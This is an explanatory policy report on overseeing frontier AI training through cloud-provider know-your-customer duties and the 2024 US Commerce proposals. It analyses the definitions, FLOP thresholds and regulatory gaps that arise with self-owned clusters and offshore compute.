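# Self-owned data centers and offshore compute: what oversight through cloud providers misses in AI training

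## How oversight of AI training through cloud providers is meant to work

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and many developers rent those chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google instead of buying them. A government that wants to oversee the most powerful AI systems could therefore learn who is training them by requiring these companies to check who their customers are and report very large jobs.

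The proposals were designed for the case in which a cloud company rents machines to an AI lab. They are harder to apply when a developer buys its own chips, leases a whole site and runs it alone, or trains in a country outside the regulating government's jurisdiction. Whether a rule still covers the training then depends on who owns the chips, who runs them, and which of these companies the rule names.

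### Why compute is a handle for regulators

Unlike chips, data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that outsiders can detect computing hardware, suppliers can withhold it, and anyone with access can count it. When they wrote, training a leading model took tens of thousands of chips in one place, joined by fast links into a cluster so that they could work together.

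Installations of this size are easy to spot, and few companies can pay for them. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trains and runs models, had about 100,000 Nvidia chips and more than 200 megawatts of power by December 2025. They also estimate that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the global total. A regulator in Washington would therefore have only a few companies to deal with. But some of these cloud providers are also among the largest AI developers. Google, for example, trains its own models on its own machines.

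The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Laws and proposals usually set a threshold in total FLOP and exempt everyone below it. The best-known threshold is 10^26 FLOP, from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The provider as a go-between

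Egan and Heim (2023) set out the fullest early version of the scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A compute provider here is any company that gives others access to computers it owns or operates. Egan and Heim borrowed their model from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their clients are and keep records on them.

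In outline, the government would set a threshold near the amount of compute used to train the current leading models and revise it as training methods improve. The provider would add up the chip-hours it bills to each customer and convert them into FLOP, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer on course to exceed the threshold would have to prove its identity by providing its incorporation papers and naming its directors and ultimate owners, and would also have to describe in general terms what the compute is for. The provider would check this information against government registries and sanctions lists, and report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, for instance because the source of their money can't be identified. If a customer reached the threshold without having passed the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

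Egan and Heim expected that few customers would cross the threshold unexpectedly. Orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and go through a sales team, so the provider usually knows about a large customer before any chips are in use. They also saw an advantage over export controls, because a provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time, whereas a seller cannot recall chips it has shipped.

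Heim and colleagues widened the provider's job to four roles:

- **Securing.** The provider guards the building, the hardware and the network, so that thieves do not get at the finished model.
- **Record keeping.** It keeps data on who used how much compute, which investigators can consult after an accident or a crime.
- **Verifying.** It checks what customers claim. If a lab says it trained several small models and no large one, the provider compares that with the usage it has measured.
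- **Enforcing.** It limits or refuses access, for example until the lab proves that it has notified the government of a large run.

Under this plan, providers would keep records but in many cases would share them only when a warrant or a specific legal duty required it.

Airlines and banks already do this sort of work for governments, though the banking record is mixed. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and banks began to file reports. Customers learned to split large cash deposits into sums below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Compute providers would need oversight too, and Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, a registry of advanced chips and perhaps licences for the providers.

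Almost none of this is law in the United States. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed one part of it, that cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that as of July 2026 the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on selling controlled goods abroad, did not directly regulate cloud access. Newer proposals still rely on providers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have them log all use and refuse large amounts of compute to unverified customers, as one part of a mechanism for pausing AI development worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald outline audits of how much compute foreign cloud companies supply to each customer, for use if the US government makes a cap on that amount a condition of buying US chips.

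### What a provider can see

Most cloud contracts for AI are for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents computing machines over a network and chooses the software that runs on them. To run this service, the provider has to know the customer's name, billing address and payment details, though a determined customer can fake some of these. It also has to know which chips the customer ordered, how many, how they are wired together and how many hours the customer has had them. Heim and colleagues rate the data on chips and hours as very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. Providers also commonly measure power draw and the traffic between machines to keep a cluster running properly.

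The provider normally does not see the customer's code, training data or settings for the run, because contracts bar it from looking. So it cannot confirm what data went into a model, or whether the lab ran a safety test it claims to have run. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, a set of hardware features that hide a customer's data even from the provider, might one day let a lab prove such facts without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had validated the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

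Cloud providers can infer more about a workload than billing records show, without reading the customer's code. Training keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data in regular patterns, whereas serving a finished model to users produces a load that rises and falls. Researchers have trained classifiers on such signals, and one set reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten kinds of model. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm ends up with a regulator. The customers in these experiments also didn't try to hide anything. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work when customers deliberately disguise their workloads.

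A customer could also split an undisguised workload across several providers so that each part stays below the threshold. Heim and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds. Each new generation of models has tended to take about ten times the compute of the last, so with a threshold just above today's models, an evader would need more than ten providers with big enough clusters and would have to go unnoticed at all of them. That seems right as long as the government keeps raising the threshold as frontier models use more compute. If the threshold lags, evasion takes even more providers, but the rule also covers many more customers who need to be checked. In either case, providers would have to share information to catch a split run, and US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

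Privacy is the other standing objection. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules, a point that *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) repeats. Heim and colleagues reply that their plan affects only a few large corporations, and that European data protection law mainly protects people, not companies. This reply is adequate for usage data but weaker for identity checks, because Egan and Heim's list includes the birth dates and home addresses of owners and key staff.

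### Counting the FLOP in a training run

The conversion from a bill to a FLOP count is one multiplication, which Avellar and Grunewald give as:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds in use

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves. It is well below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

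Take a lab with 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, and a utilisation of 40%. Together they perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second. To reach 10^26 they need 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. On the bill this appears as some 69 million chip-hours. (Heim and colleagues illustrate the same threshold with about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34%. By this formula that comes to roughly 1.6 × 10^26, so their lab would have crossed the line about a month earlier.)

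A cloud provider's billing records list the number of chips, the chip model and the hours used. The model's peak speed is publicly available, but it varies with the precision of the arithmetic, and the provider may have to guess which precision the lab uses. The records don't include utilisation, so the provider has to measure it on the machines, infer it from power draw, or assume a default.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The same cluster needs 193 days at 30% utilisation and 116 days at 50%. A provider can calculate the minimum time from the bill without guesswork, because even at full peak speed these 20,000 chips would need at least 58 days to reach 10^26 operations. The provider can rule out a reportable run before then and should start asking questions afterwards.

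Another reason to treat the billed total as a ceiling is that labs use their chips for experiments, failed attempts and customer traffic as well as for the final run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training it, so a customer whose measured total has just passed 10^26 may have done no training run larger than 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. The billed total is good enough for finding customers worth a closer look, but a regulator would need the lab's own records to prove that a particular run broke a rule.

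### Who owns, runs and pays for the machines

In practice, training an AI model involves at least five roles, and different companies can fill each of them. One owns the building, including its power supply and cooling, and another owns the chips. An operator keeps the machines running and decides who can use them. A developer trains the model. A financier, which may be a bank, a fund or a parent company, provides the money. The description so far has simplified this to two companies, one that owns and runs the chips and bills for their use, and one that trains the model.

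Four common arrangements divide these roles differently. Cloud rental is the IaaS described above. In a bare-metal rental, the customer rents whole physical machines that a provider owns and no other customer shares. In a dedicated lease, one tenant leases a building or campus with power and cooling, and runs the machines in it. Under full ownership, the lab owns all of this itself.

| Arrangement | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Operator | Trainer of the model | Financier |
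|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental (IaaS) | Provider, or its landlord | Provider | Provider | Lab, as customer | Provider's investors and lenders |
| Bare-metal rental | Provider, or its landlord | Provider | Provider for hardware and network; lab for all software | Lab, as customer | Provider's investors and lenders |
| Dedicated lease | Landlord | Usually the tenant | Tenant | Lab, as tenant or as the tenant's customer | Landlord's lenders for the site; tenant's backers for the chips |
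| Full ownership | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab's investors, lenders or parent company |

These types are simplified, and real contracts mix them. A provider may rent its building, and a finance company may hold title to the chips.

With each row down the table, the outsider with a view of the training run sees less. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider can usually measure utilisation, or how hard the chips are working. With bare metal, the provider still controls the network and bills by the machine, but Heim and colleagues note that utilisation becomes difficult to collect because the customer runs all the software. The provider can still fill in the other three numbers in the formula.

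In a dedicated lease, the landlord may never handle the chips. It meters the power, and could infer from a 200-megawatt draw that the tenant has a cluster on the scale of Abilene. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Such a landlord also falls outside the definition of a compute provider, because it supplies only space and electricity. If the tenant is a cloud company serving a lab, that company is the provider, but if the lab itself is the tenant, there is no provider.

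### Where the scheme runs out

When a lab owns and runs its own chips, no independent company has billing records to check or can cut off the lab's access. The lab probably has better usage data than any cloud provider would, but it is also the party under scrutiny. Egan and Heim left room for in-house compute in their scheme, and Heim and colleagues insist that a technology company should not escape oversight by labelling its usage as internal. They concede, though, that a firm that is both provider and developer has a strong incentive to report falsely, and they have the same concern about close partnerships such as those of OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. They propose direct inspection, rewards for whistleblowers, and rules like those for corporations that own banks.

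Those measures are sensible, but they are a different scheme. Oversight through a cloud provider was attractive because the provider already had the data and was somewhat independent of the lab. Without a provider, the government must regulate the developer directly, which requires both inspectors who can read a cluster's logs and a law that covers developers or chip owners.

The other gap is jurisdiction. Even when a provider exists and keeps excellent records, it may be incorporated abroad. A lab may also use chips in another country over a network, which is called remote access. Ownership gives the US government some leverage. Egan and Heim counted between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, most of them owned by US technology companies. But authority over a company does not automatically extend to everything it keeps overseas. Congress had to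 pass the CLOUD Act in 2018 after US investigators had trouble getting data that American providers stored in foreign data centers.

Strict duties in one country may also push business to another. To prevent this, Heim and colleagues suggest common international standards, coordinated by a body like the one for rules against money laundering, or a group of countries that sells advanced chips only to states with comparable oversight. They acknowledge that nobody knows how readily labs and providers would move to avoid supervision, and they leave the legal side largely unexplored.

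Oversight through cloud providers misses a lab that owns a cluster abroad, because the lab isn't renting from a provider and the cluster is outside the country. The government can then regulate only the chip seller, if export law covers the sale, and the lab itself, if it has staff or customers in the country.

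## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on chips, proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. BIS has not issued a final rule, so the proposal is not binding. It is still useful to examine because it defines who counts as a cloud provider and who counts as foreign, and those definitions determine which labs such a rule can reach.

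### Two executive orders behind one rule

The first of the two orders behind the proposal, Executive Order 13984, concerns hacking. President Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021) explain in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* that he acted under a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving on before investigators could identify them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might keep no record of their customers. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which IaaS providers would verify foreign account holders, and it let the department restrict the accounts of foreign hackers.

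The AI provisions began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who uses their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The order also called for providers to make their foreign resellers verify their customers' identities.

Commerce combined all of this into one proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), compares the identity checks to know-your-customer duties in other industries.

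### Who counts as a provider, and who counts as foreign

The proposed text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), broadly defines an IaaS product as any product or service "offered to a consumer" that supplies processing, storage, networks or similar resources, and on which the consumer can run software it chooses. The definition explicitly includes bare-metal servers.

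A US IaaS provider is any "United States person" that offers an IaaS product. That term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and any person located in the United States. American resellers of cloud services also count as providers. In the preamble to the rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Department of Commerce estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies would be affected. The top figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't resell cloud services.

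The definition excludes foreign subsidiaries of American companies. When Commerce first asked for comments in 2021, several companies and groups argued that including subsidiaries would exceed the 2021 order, and the department agreed. An American cloud company's European branch therefore has a provider's duties, because it is legally part of the company, but a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland does not, even if its machines and service are identical.

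Under the proposal, a customer is whoever signs up for the account, and a foreign customer is one that is not a US person. A French citizen living in Seattle is a US person under this definition because she is located in the country.

The provider would also have to identify the beneficial owners of a corporate customer, meaning the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it. An American company with a foreign beneficial owner would therefore still face some identity checks.

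### What the provider would have to check

Each provider would write and run a customer identification program. Before opening an account, the provider would collect enough information to decide whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they all are, the provider would have no further duties for that account.

The provider would need to collect each foreign customer's or foreign owner's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, along with the places where the customer will use the service. It would also log the IP addresses the customer uses to access the account. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to verify.

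The provider could choose its own method of checking, with or without documents, as long as it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. Its program would have to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. The provider would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify the program to Commerce every year. The certification would include the number of unverified foreign accounts and the methods the provider uses to detect large training runs.

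Foreign resellers would have to meet the same standards, and the American provider would have to make sure that they did. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

Providers could ask for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran an approved program for detecting and stopping abuse. Exempt providers would still have to report AI training. Violations could bring civil penalties of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

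In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme that would have applied only to customers near a compute threshold, whatever their nationality. Under the BIS proposal, by contrast, a provider would have to verify a foreign student renting one small server, but could stop checking an American lab with 100,000 chips once it had established that the lab and its owners were American.

### When a training run becomes reportable

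The reporting duty would apply to large AI models that could help with what the rule calls "malicious cyber-enabled activity", for example by finding software vulnerabilities or automating fraud. A model would also have to meet technical conditions, which Commerce planned to publish separately and update as the technology changed. The proposal sets no FLOP threshold, though the department mentioned compute as a possible condition. Until Commerce set its own test, an interim one in Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above a stated capacity.

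The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. Signing a contract that could result in such a model is enough, so the clock may start before any training does. Commerce gave four examples:

- A foreign company agrees with a US provider to train a qualifying model on the provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a qualifying model.
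- An American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, and discovers partway through that the model will qualify after all.
- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on computers housed in another company's building. The company doing the training has to report, and Commerce puts no duty on the owner of the building.

"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a provider's willful avoidance of the facts. A provider could not protect itself by refusing to look at its billing records. If a foreign AI lab rented 20,000 advanced chips for five months, the provider would struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect a large training run.

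In the report, the provider would identify the customer and estimate the number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protects the trained model from theft and list any relevant security breaches in the past four years. The provider would not need permission to go ahead. Commerce would learn about the run and could ask further questions, but the reporting section gives it no power to stop the training.

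### Five customers under the rule

The table applies the definitions to five customers, assuming that BIS had adopted the rule as proposed, that each customer is training a model that meets the technical conditions, and that any provider involved knows it.

| Customer | Must anyone verify its identity? | Must anyone report the training? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lab on a US cloud | No, once the provider has established that the lab and its beneficial owners are US persons | No | "entity organized under the laws of the United States" |
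| The lab's foreign subsidiary, with its own account on the same cloud | Yes, the cloud provider | Yes, the cloud provider | "a customer that is not a United States person" |
| Foreign lab renting bare metal in the US | Yes, the rental company | Yes, the rental company | "bare-metal servers" |
| Lab running its own chips for its own models | No | No | "offered to a consumer" |
| US lab renting from a foreign provider abroad | No | No | "any United States person that offers" |

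When a US lab uses a US cloud, the provider would still ask who owns the lab. If a non-American founder living in Paris held 30% of the shares, she would be a foreign beneficial owner, and the provider would have to verify her identity. If a French investment fund held the 30% instead, the fund would not be a beneficial owner, because only individuals can be. The provider would have to find out whether any person behind the fund controls the lab or owns at least a quarter of it.

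It is unclear whether the founder's stake would also make the lab's training reportable. The duty covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", which doesn't obviously include an American lab training a model for itself. But the report must include the name of a foreign beneficial owner, which suggests that Commerce had customers like this lab in mind.

If an American lab owns a subsidiary incorporated in Britain, for example, the cloud provider would have to treat the subsidiary as foreign, even if the lab owns all of it, because it is not organised under US law. A British branch of the lab would count as a US person because it is part of the American company.

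The lab may be able to choose between these outcomes, because the customer is the company that contracts for the account. The American parent could sign the contract and let the subsidiary's engineers use the machines. BIS might object that the exemption covers accounts opened "for use by" a US person, and this account is for the subsidiary. That reading seems reasonable, but the provider would first have to find out that the subsidiary was using an account with the parent's name on all the paperwork.

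The proposed rule works best when the customer is a foreign lab renting bare metal. The lab runs all the software itself, but the rental company still owns the hardware and offers access to it, which is enough to make it a provider. A foreign-owned rental company can't easily avoid the duty to identify foreign customers, since any person located in the United States is a US person.

That last clause is also ambiguous because the text includes no test for where a company is located. If the foreign lab has an office in San Francisco, it might argue that it too is located in the United States and is therefore not a foreign customer. If the lab leases only a building and installs its own chips, it has no IaaS provider.

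**The lab with its own chips.** The rule has nothing to attach to here, whether the lab is American or foreign. There is no product offered to a consumer, no account and no customer. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce describes IaaS as a service in which the consumer contracts with a third party for access to hardware, and this lab has no third party. (BIS made a separate proposal later in 2024 to have owners of large clusters report to it directly.)

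The lab could take on duties by doing business with others. If it sold spare capacity to outsiders, it would become their provider. If it trained a model for a foreign client, the example of the computers in another company's building suggests that it would have to report the run. The reporting duty doesn't fit this case neatly, since it formally falls only on IaaS providers, and a company that trains a model to order may not be renting out computing in the ordinary sense.

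The proposed rule would not cover a US lab that rents machines abroad from a foreign provider. The lab's nationality, the provider's nationality and the machines' location would each weaken the rule's hold even on their own. The result would be the same if the provider were an American cloud company's foreign subsidiary. If the foreign provider were reselling capacity from an American cloud, it would need its own customer identification program, but it could stop checking once it had established that the lab and its owners were US persons.

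So the rule would reach the second and third customers, though a determined lab might avoid it even there by changing which company signs the contract. These gaps stem more from the purpose of the 2021 order than from poor drafting. The order was meant to find foreign hackers on American servers, so an American lab's training run is irrelevant to it.

### What the industry objected to

Voci (2024) and a colleague set out the cloud companies' side of the argument in a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include global cloud providers. They asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order and to rely on good security practice instead of identity checks.

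Their main argument is that the checks depend on criminals telling the truth. Hackers use stolen credentials, prepaid cards and temporary servers, and can pass as Americans. Some commenters had made the same point in 2021. This is a strong objection to the identity program as a measure against hacking, but it is less persuasive against checks on AI labs, because labs don't use prepaid cards to rent thousands of chips for months.

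The Chamber also warned about lost business and about cost, especially for small providers that would have to set up compliance teams. Banks worldwide follow common standards for identifying customers, but foreign cloud companies generally don't verify identity, so customers who dislike the American rules can switch to a foreign provider. European regulators already distrust American access to their citizens' data, and the Chamber feared that the rule would strengthen the case for excluding American clouds from Europe. It suggested limiting the checks to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting allies. That would remove much of the burden, but it would also exempt foreign subsidiaries in allied countries.

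Two further objections concern AI training in particular. The first is that the Stored Communications Act restricts when providers may disclose customer records without legal process or the customer's consent, and the Chamber could not see how the reporting duty fits within the Act's exceptions. The second is that providers have no direct access to a customer's training or cybersecurity practices, which Commerce wanted in the report. Heim and colleagues found similar limits on what providers can see.

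The Chamber proposed a simpler trigger that uses only facts a provider can normally see. A provider would report a foreign customer from a country of concern who used a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, on export-controlled advanced chips within a limited period, such as three months. The time limit is meant to exempt customers who pass the threshold slowly while doing other things, but it would also exempt some large training runs. The lab in the earlier example, with 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation, performs about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. It would reach 10^26 after 145 days without triggering a report, unless the provider counted the chips' peak speed instead of their actual use.

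Commerce has given no formal reply to the 2024 objections, since agencies normally answer such comments when they issue a final rule. In its 2024 preamble, it answered the comments from 2021. On cost, it let providers fit their programs to their size and risks, and let American resellers adopt the program of the provider they buy from. On privacy, it stated that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions in the relevant laws, without analyzing them in detail. Neither answer addresses the Stored Communications Act.

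### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

Comments on the rule closed on 29 April 2024. That August, the Federal Register's *Spring 2024 Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (2024) listed it at the final stage, meaning Commerce then intended to finish it, but apparently it did not. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, has listed the rule as "processing consultation" since the day comments closed.

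The 2024 proposal is absent from the list of active and completed BIS rules in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That list does include a rule on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but it is a separate project aimed at services supplied by companies tied to foreign adversaries. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised Commerce's agenda in September 2025, in *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, and in July 2026, in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. Neither summary lists the proposal among completed or withdrawn rules, but both cover only a selection of trade-related rules, so the omission doesn't prove that the proposal is still formally pending. Commerce has most likely set it aside without announcing a withdrawal.

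Commerce could no longer rely on Order 14110 to revive the rule, because President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. It was the basis for the training reports and for the explicit duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. His revocation did not cover Order 13984, which he issued in 2021. That order supports identity checks by American providers, exemptions from them, and restrictions on the accounts of foreign hackers. It may also support some checks on resellers' customers, because it refers to foreign persons who are a "lessee or sub-lessee" of cloud services. The order's legal force depends on the 2015 cyber emergency, which lapses unless the president renews it each year.

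A final rule based on Order 13984 alone could therefore still require a cloud company to identify the foreign subsidiary and the foreign lab renting bare metal. The government would need a new order or an act of Congress to make the company report what those customers train.

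## The 2024 US proposal to make owners of large clusters report

A lab that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider, so the customer-identification rule of January 2024 would not have applied to it. But in one of the orders behind that rule, President Biden also told the Commerce Department to collect reports directly from AI developers and from the owners of large clusters. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to do this, which would have covered a company that owns its chips and does not rent them out. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal has no legal force today.

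### Two duties in Order 14110

Both duties are in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). One applies to companies that are developing, or show an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is large, general-purpose, and could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The developer would have to tell the government about its current and planned training, who holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and how it protects the training and the weights. It would also have to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

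The other duty concerns hardware. Any company, other organisation or individual that acquires, develops or possesses a large-scale computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power. The duty would apply whether the owner trains models on the cluster, rents it out or leaves it idle.

Biden left the technical definitions to the Commerce Department and set interim thresholds. The duty to report a model applied if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach the biological threshold in about three days. The duty to report a cluster applied from a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

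On 26 January 2024, before it had proposed any rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule would have replaced this one-time survey with regular reports.

### What BIS changed in the proposed rule

In the proposed rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), BIS kept the figures of 10^26 and 10^20 but changed the conditions around them.

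| | Order 14110, interim thresholds | BIS proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Network links | Over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | Within a single data center | No condition |
| Model | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
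| Biological model | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |

Under both texts, two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even if no cable runs directly between them. BIS excluded the higher top speeds that manufacturers can quote by using sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips calculations involving zeros. The agency also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting the pair as one.

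The higher network speed narrows the definition by excluding clusters with slower links. But without the single-site condition, a company could no longer stay below the threshold just by dividing its chips between two buildings.

The model threshold changed less visibly. The order counts all the compute used to train a model, while the rule counts the compute in a training run. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning after the initial training, but did not say whether the stages add up to one run. If a lab spends 7 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the order's threshold. Under the rule, the lab could argue that it had done two smaller runs. BIS could reply that its definition covers "any process by which an AI model learns", which seems broad enough to include both stages together.

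### Who would report, and how often

The duties would fall on a "covered U.S. person". The definition is almost the same as that of a US person in the customer-identification rule, but its last category is "any person (individual) located in the United States". Because of the word "individual", a foreign company that owned a cluster in Texas in its own name would not be covered. If it held the cluster through an American subsidiary, the subsidiary would be covered.

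BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time and that respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

Each quarter, by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would email the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of any training runs and clusters above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. A lab that already planned to open a second 100,000-chip cluster in September would have to report it by 15 April. BIS would then send questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-ups. After that, it would have to keep emailing for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

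The topics listed for these questions come almost word for word from the order's reporting duty for models, and none concerns clusters. A cluster's location and computing power appear only in the preamble. BIS could still ask about them, because the list isn't exhaustive. But a company that owned a cluster and trained nothing could not tell from the draft what it would have to disclose. The rule also would not let BIS approve or stop a training run.

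It is also unclear who reports when several companies share a cluster. A landlord that supplies only the building and electricity does not possess the chips. But if a finance company holds title to the chips in a lab's data center, the finance company has acquired the cluster and the lab possesses it. Both might have to report, which would at least let BIS compare the two accounts.

### How many chips the thresholds mean

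An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. The cluster threshold of 10^20 therefore corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in 29 days.

Now take a lab with 80,000 H100s. Its theoretical maximum is 8 × 10^19 operations per second, so it does not have to report the cluster. Its actual training speed is:

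80,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second

At that speed, it reaches 10^26 operations in about 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days. The model duty therefore covers any longer run, and the lab would have to report such a run in advance if it had planned it by the previous quarterly date.

The model reporting duty also covers owners of much smaller clusters if they train for long enough. The lab with 20,000 chips in the earlier example would have to report a run of more than 145 days. The cluster reporting duty adds owners that do no large training runs of their own, such as cloud companies, or labs that use their chips mainly to serve customers.

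Some training escapes both duties. The lab with 80,000 chips could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations in about 33 days and complete eleven such models in a year without reporting any of them. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the reliance on computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. BIS acknowledged that the 10^26 threshold exceeded the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use, and planned to update the figures as the technology changed.

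The chip counts also depend on the number format, which neither text specifies. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and labs can use 8-bit for much of a training run. At the 8-bit speed, 50,000 chips reach the cluster threshold and the lab with 80,000 is well above it. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster figure, but a company could reasonably have used the slower one, and BIS would have needed to clarify this in a final rule.

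### A cluster abroad and a run split between sites

An American lab that owned 120,000 H100s in Norway would have to report both the cluster and any large training run on it, because the duties depend on who owns the machines, wherever they are. If the lab instead rented the chips from a Norwegian company, it would still have to report the run, because it would be the one conducting it. The customer-identification rule did not cover that case.

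The lab could weaken this by having a Norwegian subsidiary own the cluster. The definition of a covered US person names foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries. BIS might treat the parent as possessing its subsidiary's machines, though nothing in the text says so. If engineers in California run the training over a network, the American company is probably still conducting it and has to report. If the subsidiary's own staff do the work, the model duty may not apply either. (An American citizen on that staff would be a covered person in her own right, but BIS expected reports from 15 companies at most, so it can hardly have had individual engineers in mind.)

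Suppose the lab keeps 60,000 chips in Ohio and 60,000 in Texas. Each site has a maximum of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, so neither meets the order's definition of a cluster. Under the proposed rule, the two sites would form one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second if "data center networking" faster than 300 Gbit/s connected them. BIS did not define that phrase, and it is debatable whether it includes a fibre line between two states.

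The answer matters less for the model duty, which has no condition about networks or location. If the lab trains one model across both sites at 40% utilisation, the run passes 10^26 operations after about 24 days and the lab has to report it. Unlike a cloud provider that hosts one share of a split run, a lab that reports on itself knows the total. To avoid reporting, it would have to lie, or divide the run among separate companies and argue that none of them conducted the whole.

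### The Defense Production Act and the objections to it

Biden based both duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. BIS already used the Act to survey industries. Under it, the government may require reports from any person, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including to study what the industrial base can do.

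BIS connected AI to this purpose by arguing that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models and will come to depend on more powerful ones. It said the government therefore needs to know which American companies can build such models, and whether the models are reliable and secure enough for defence work. BIS added that the defence industry must prepare for enemies who use them to develop weapons.

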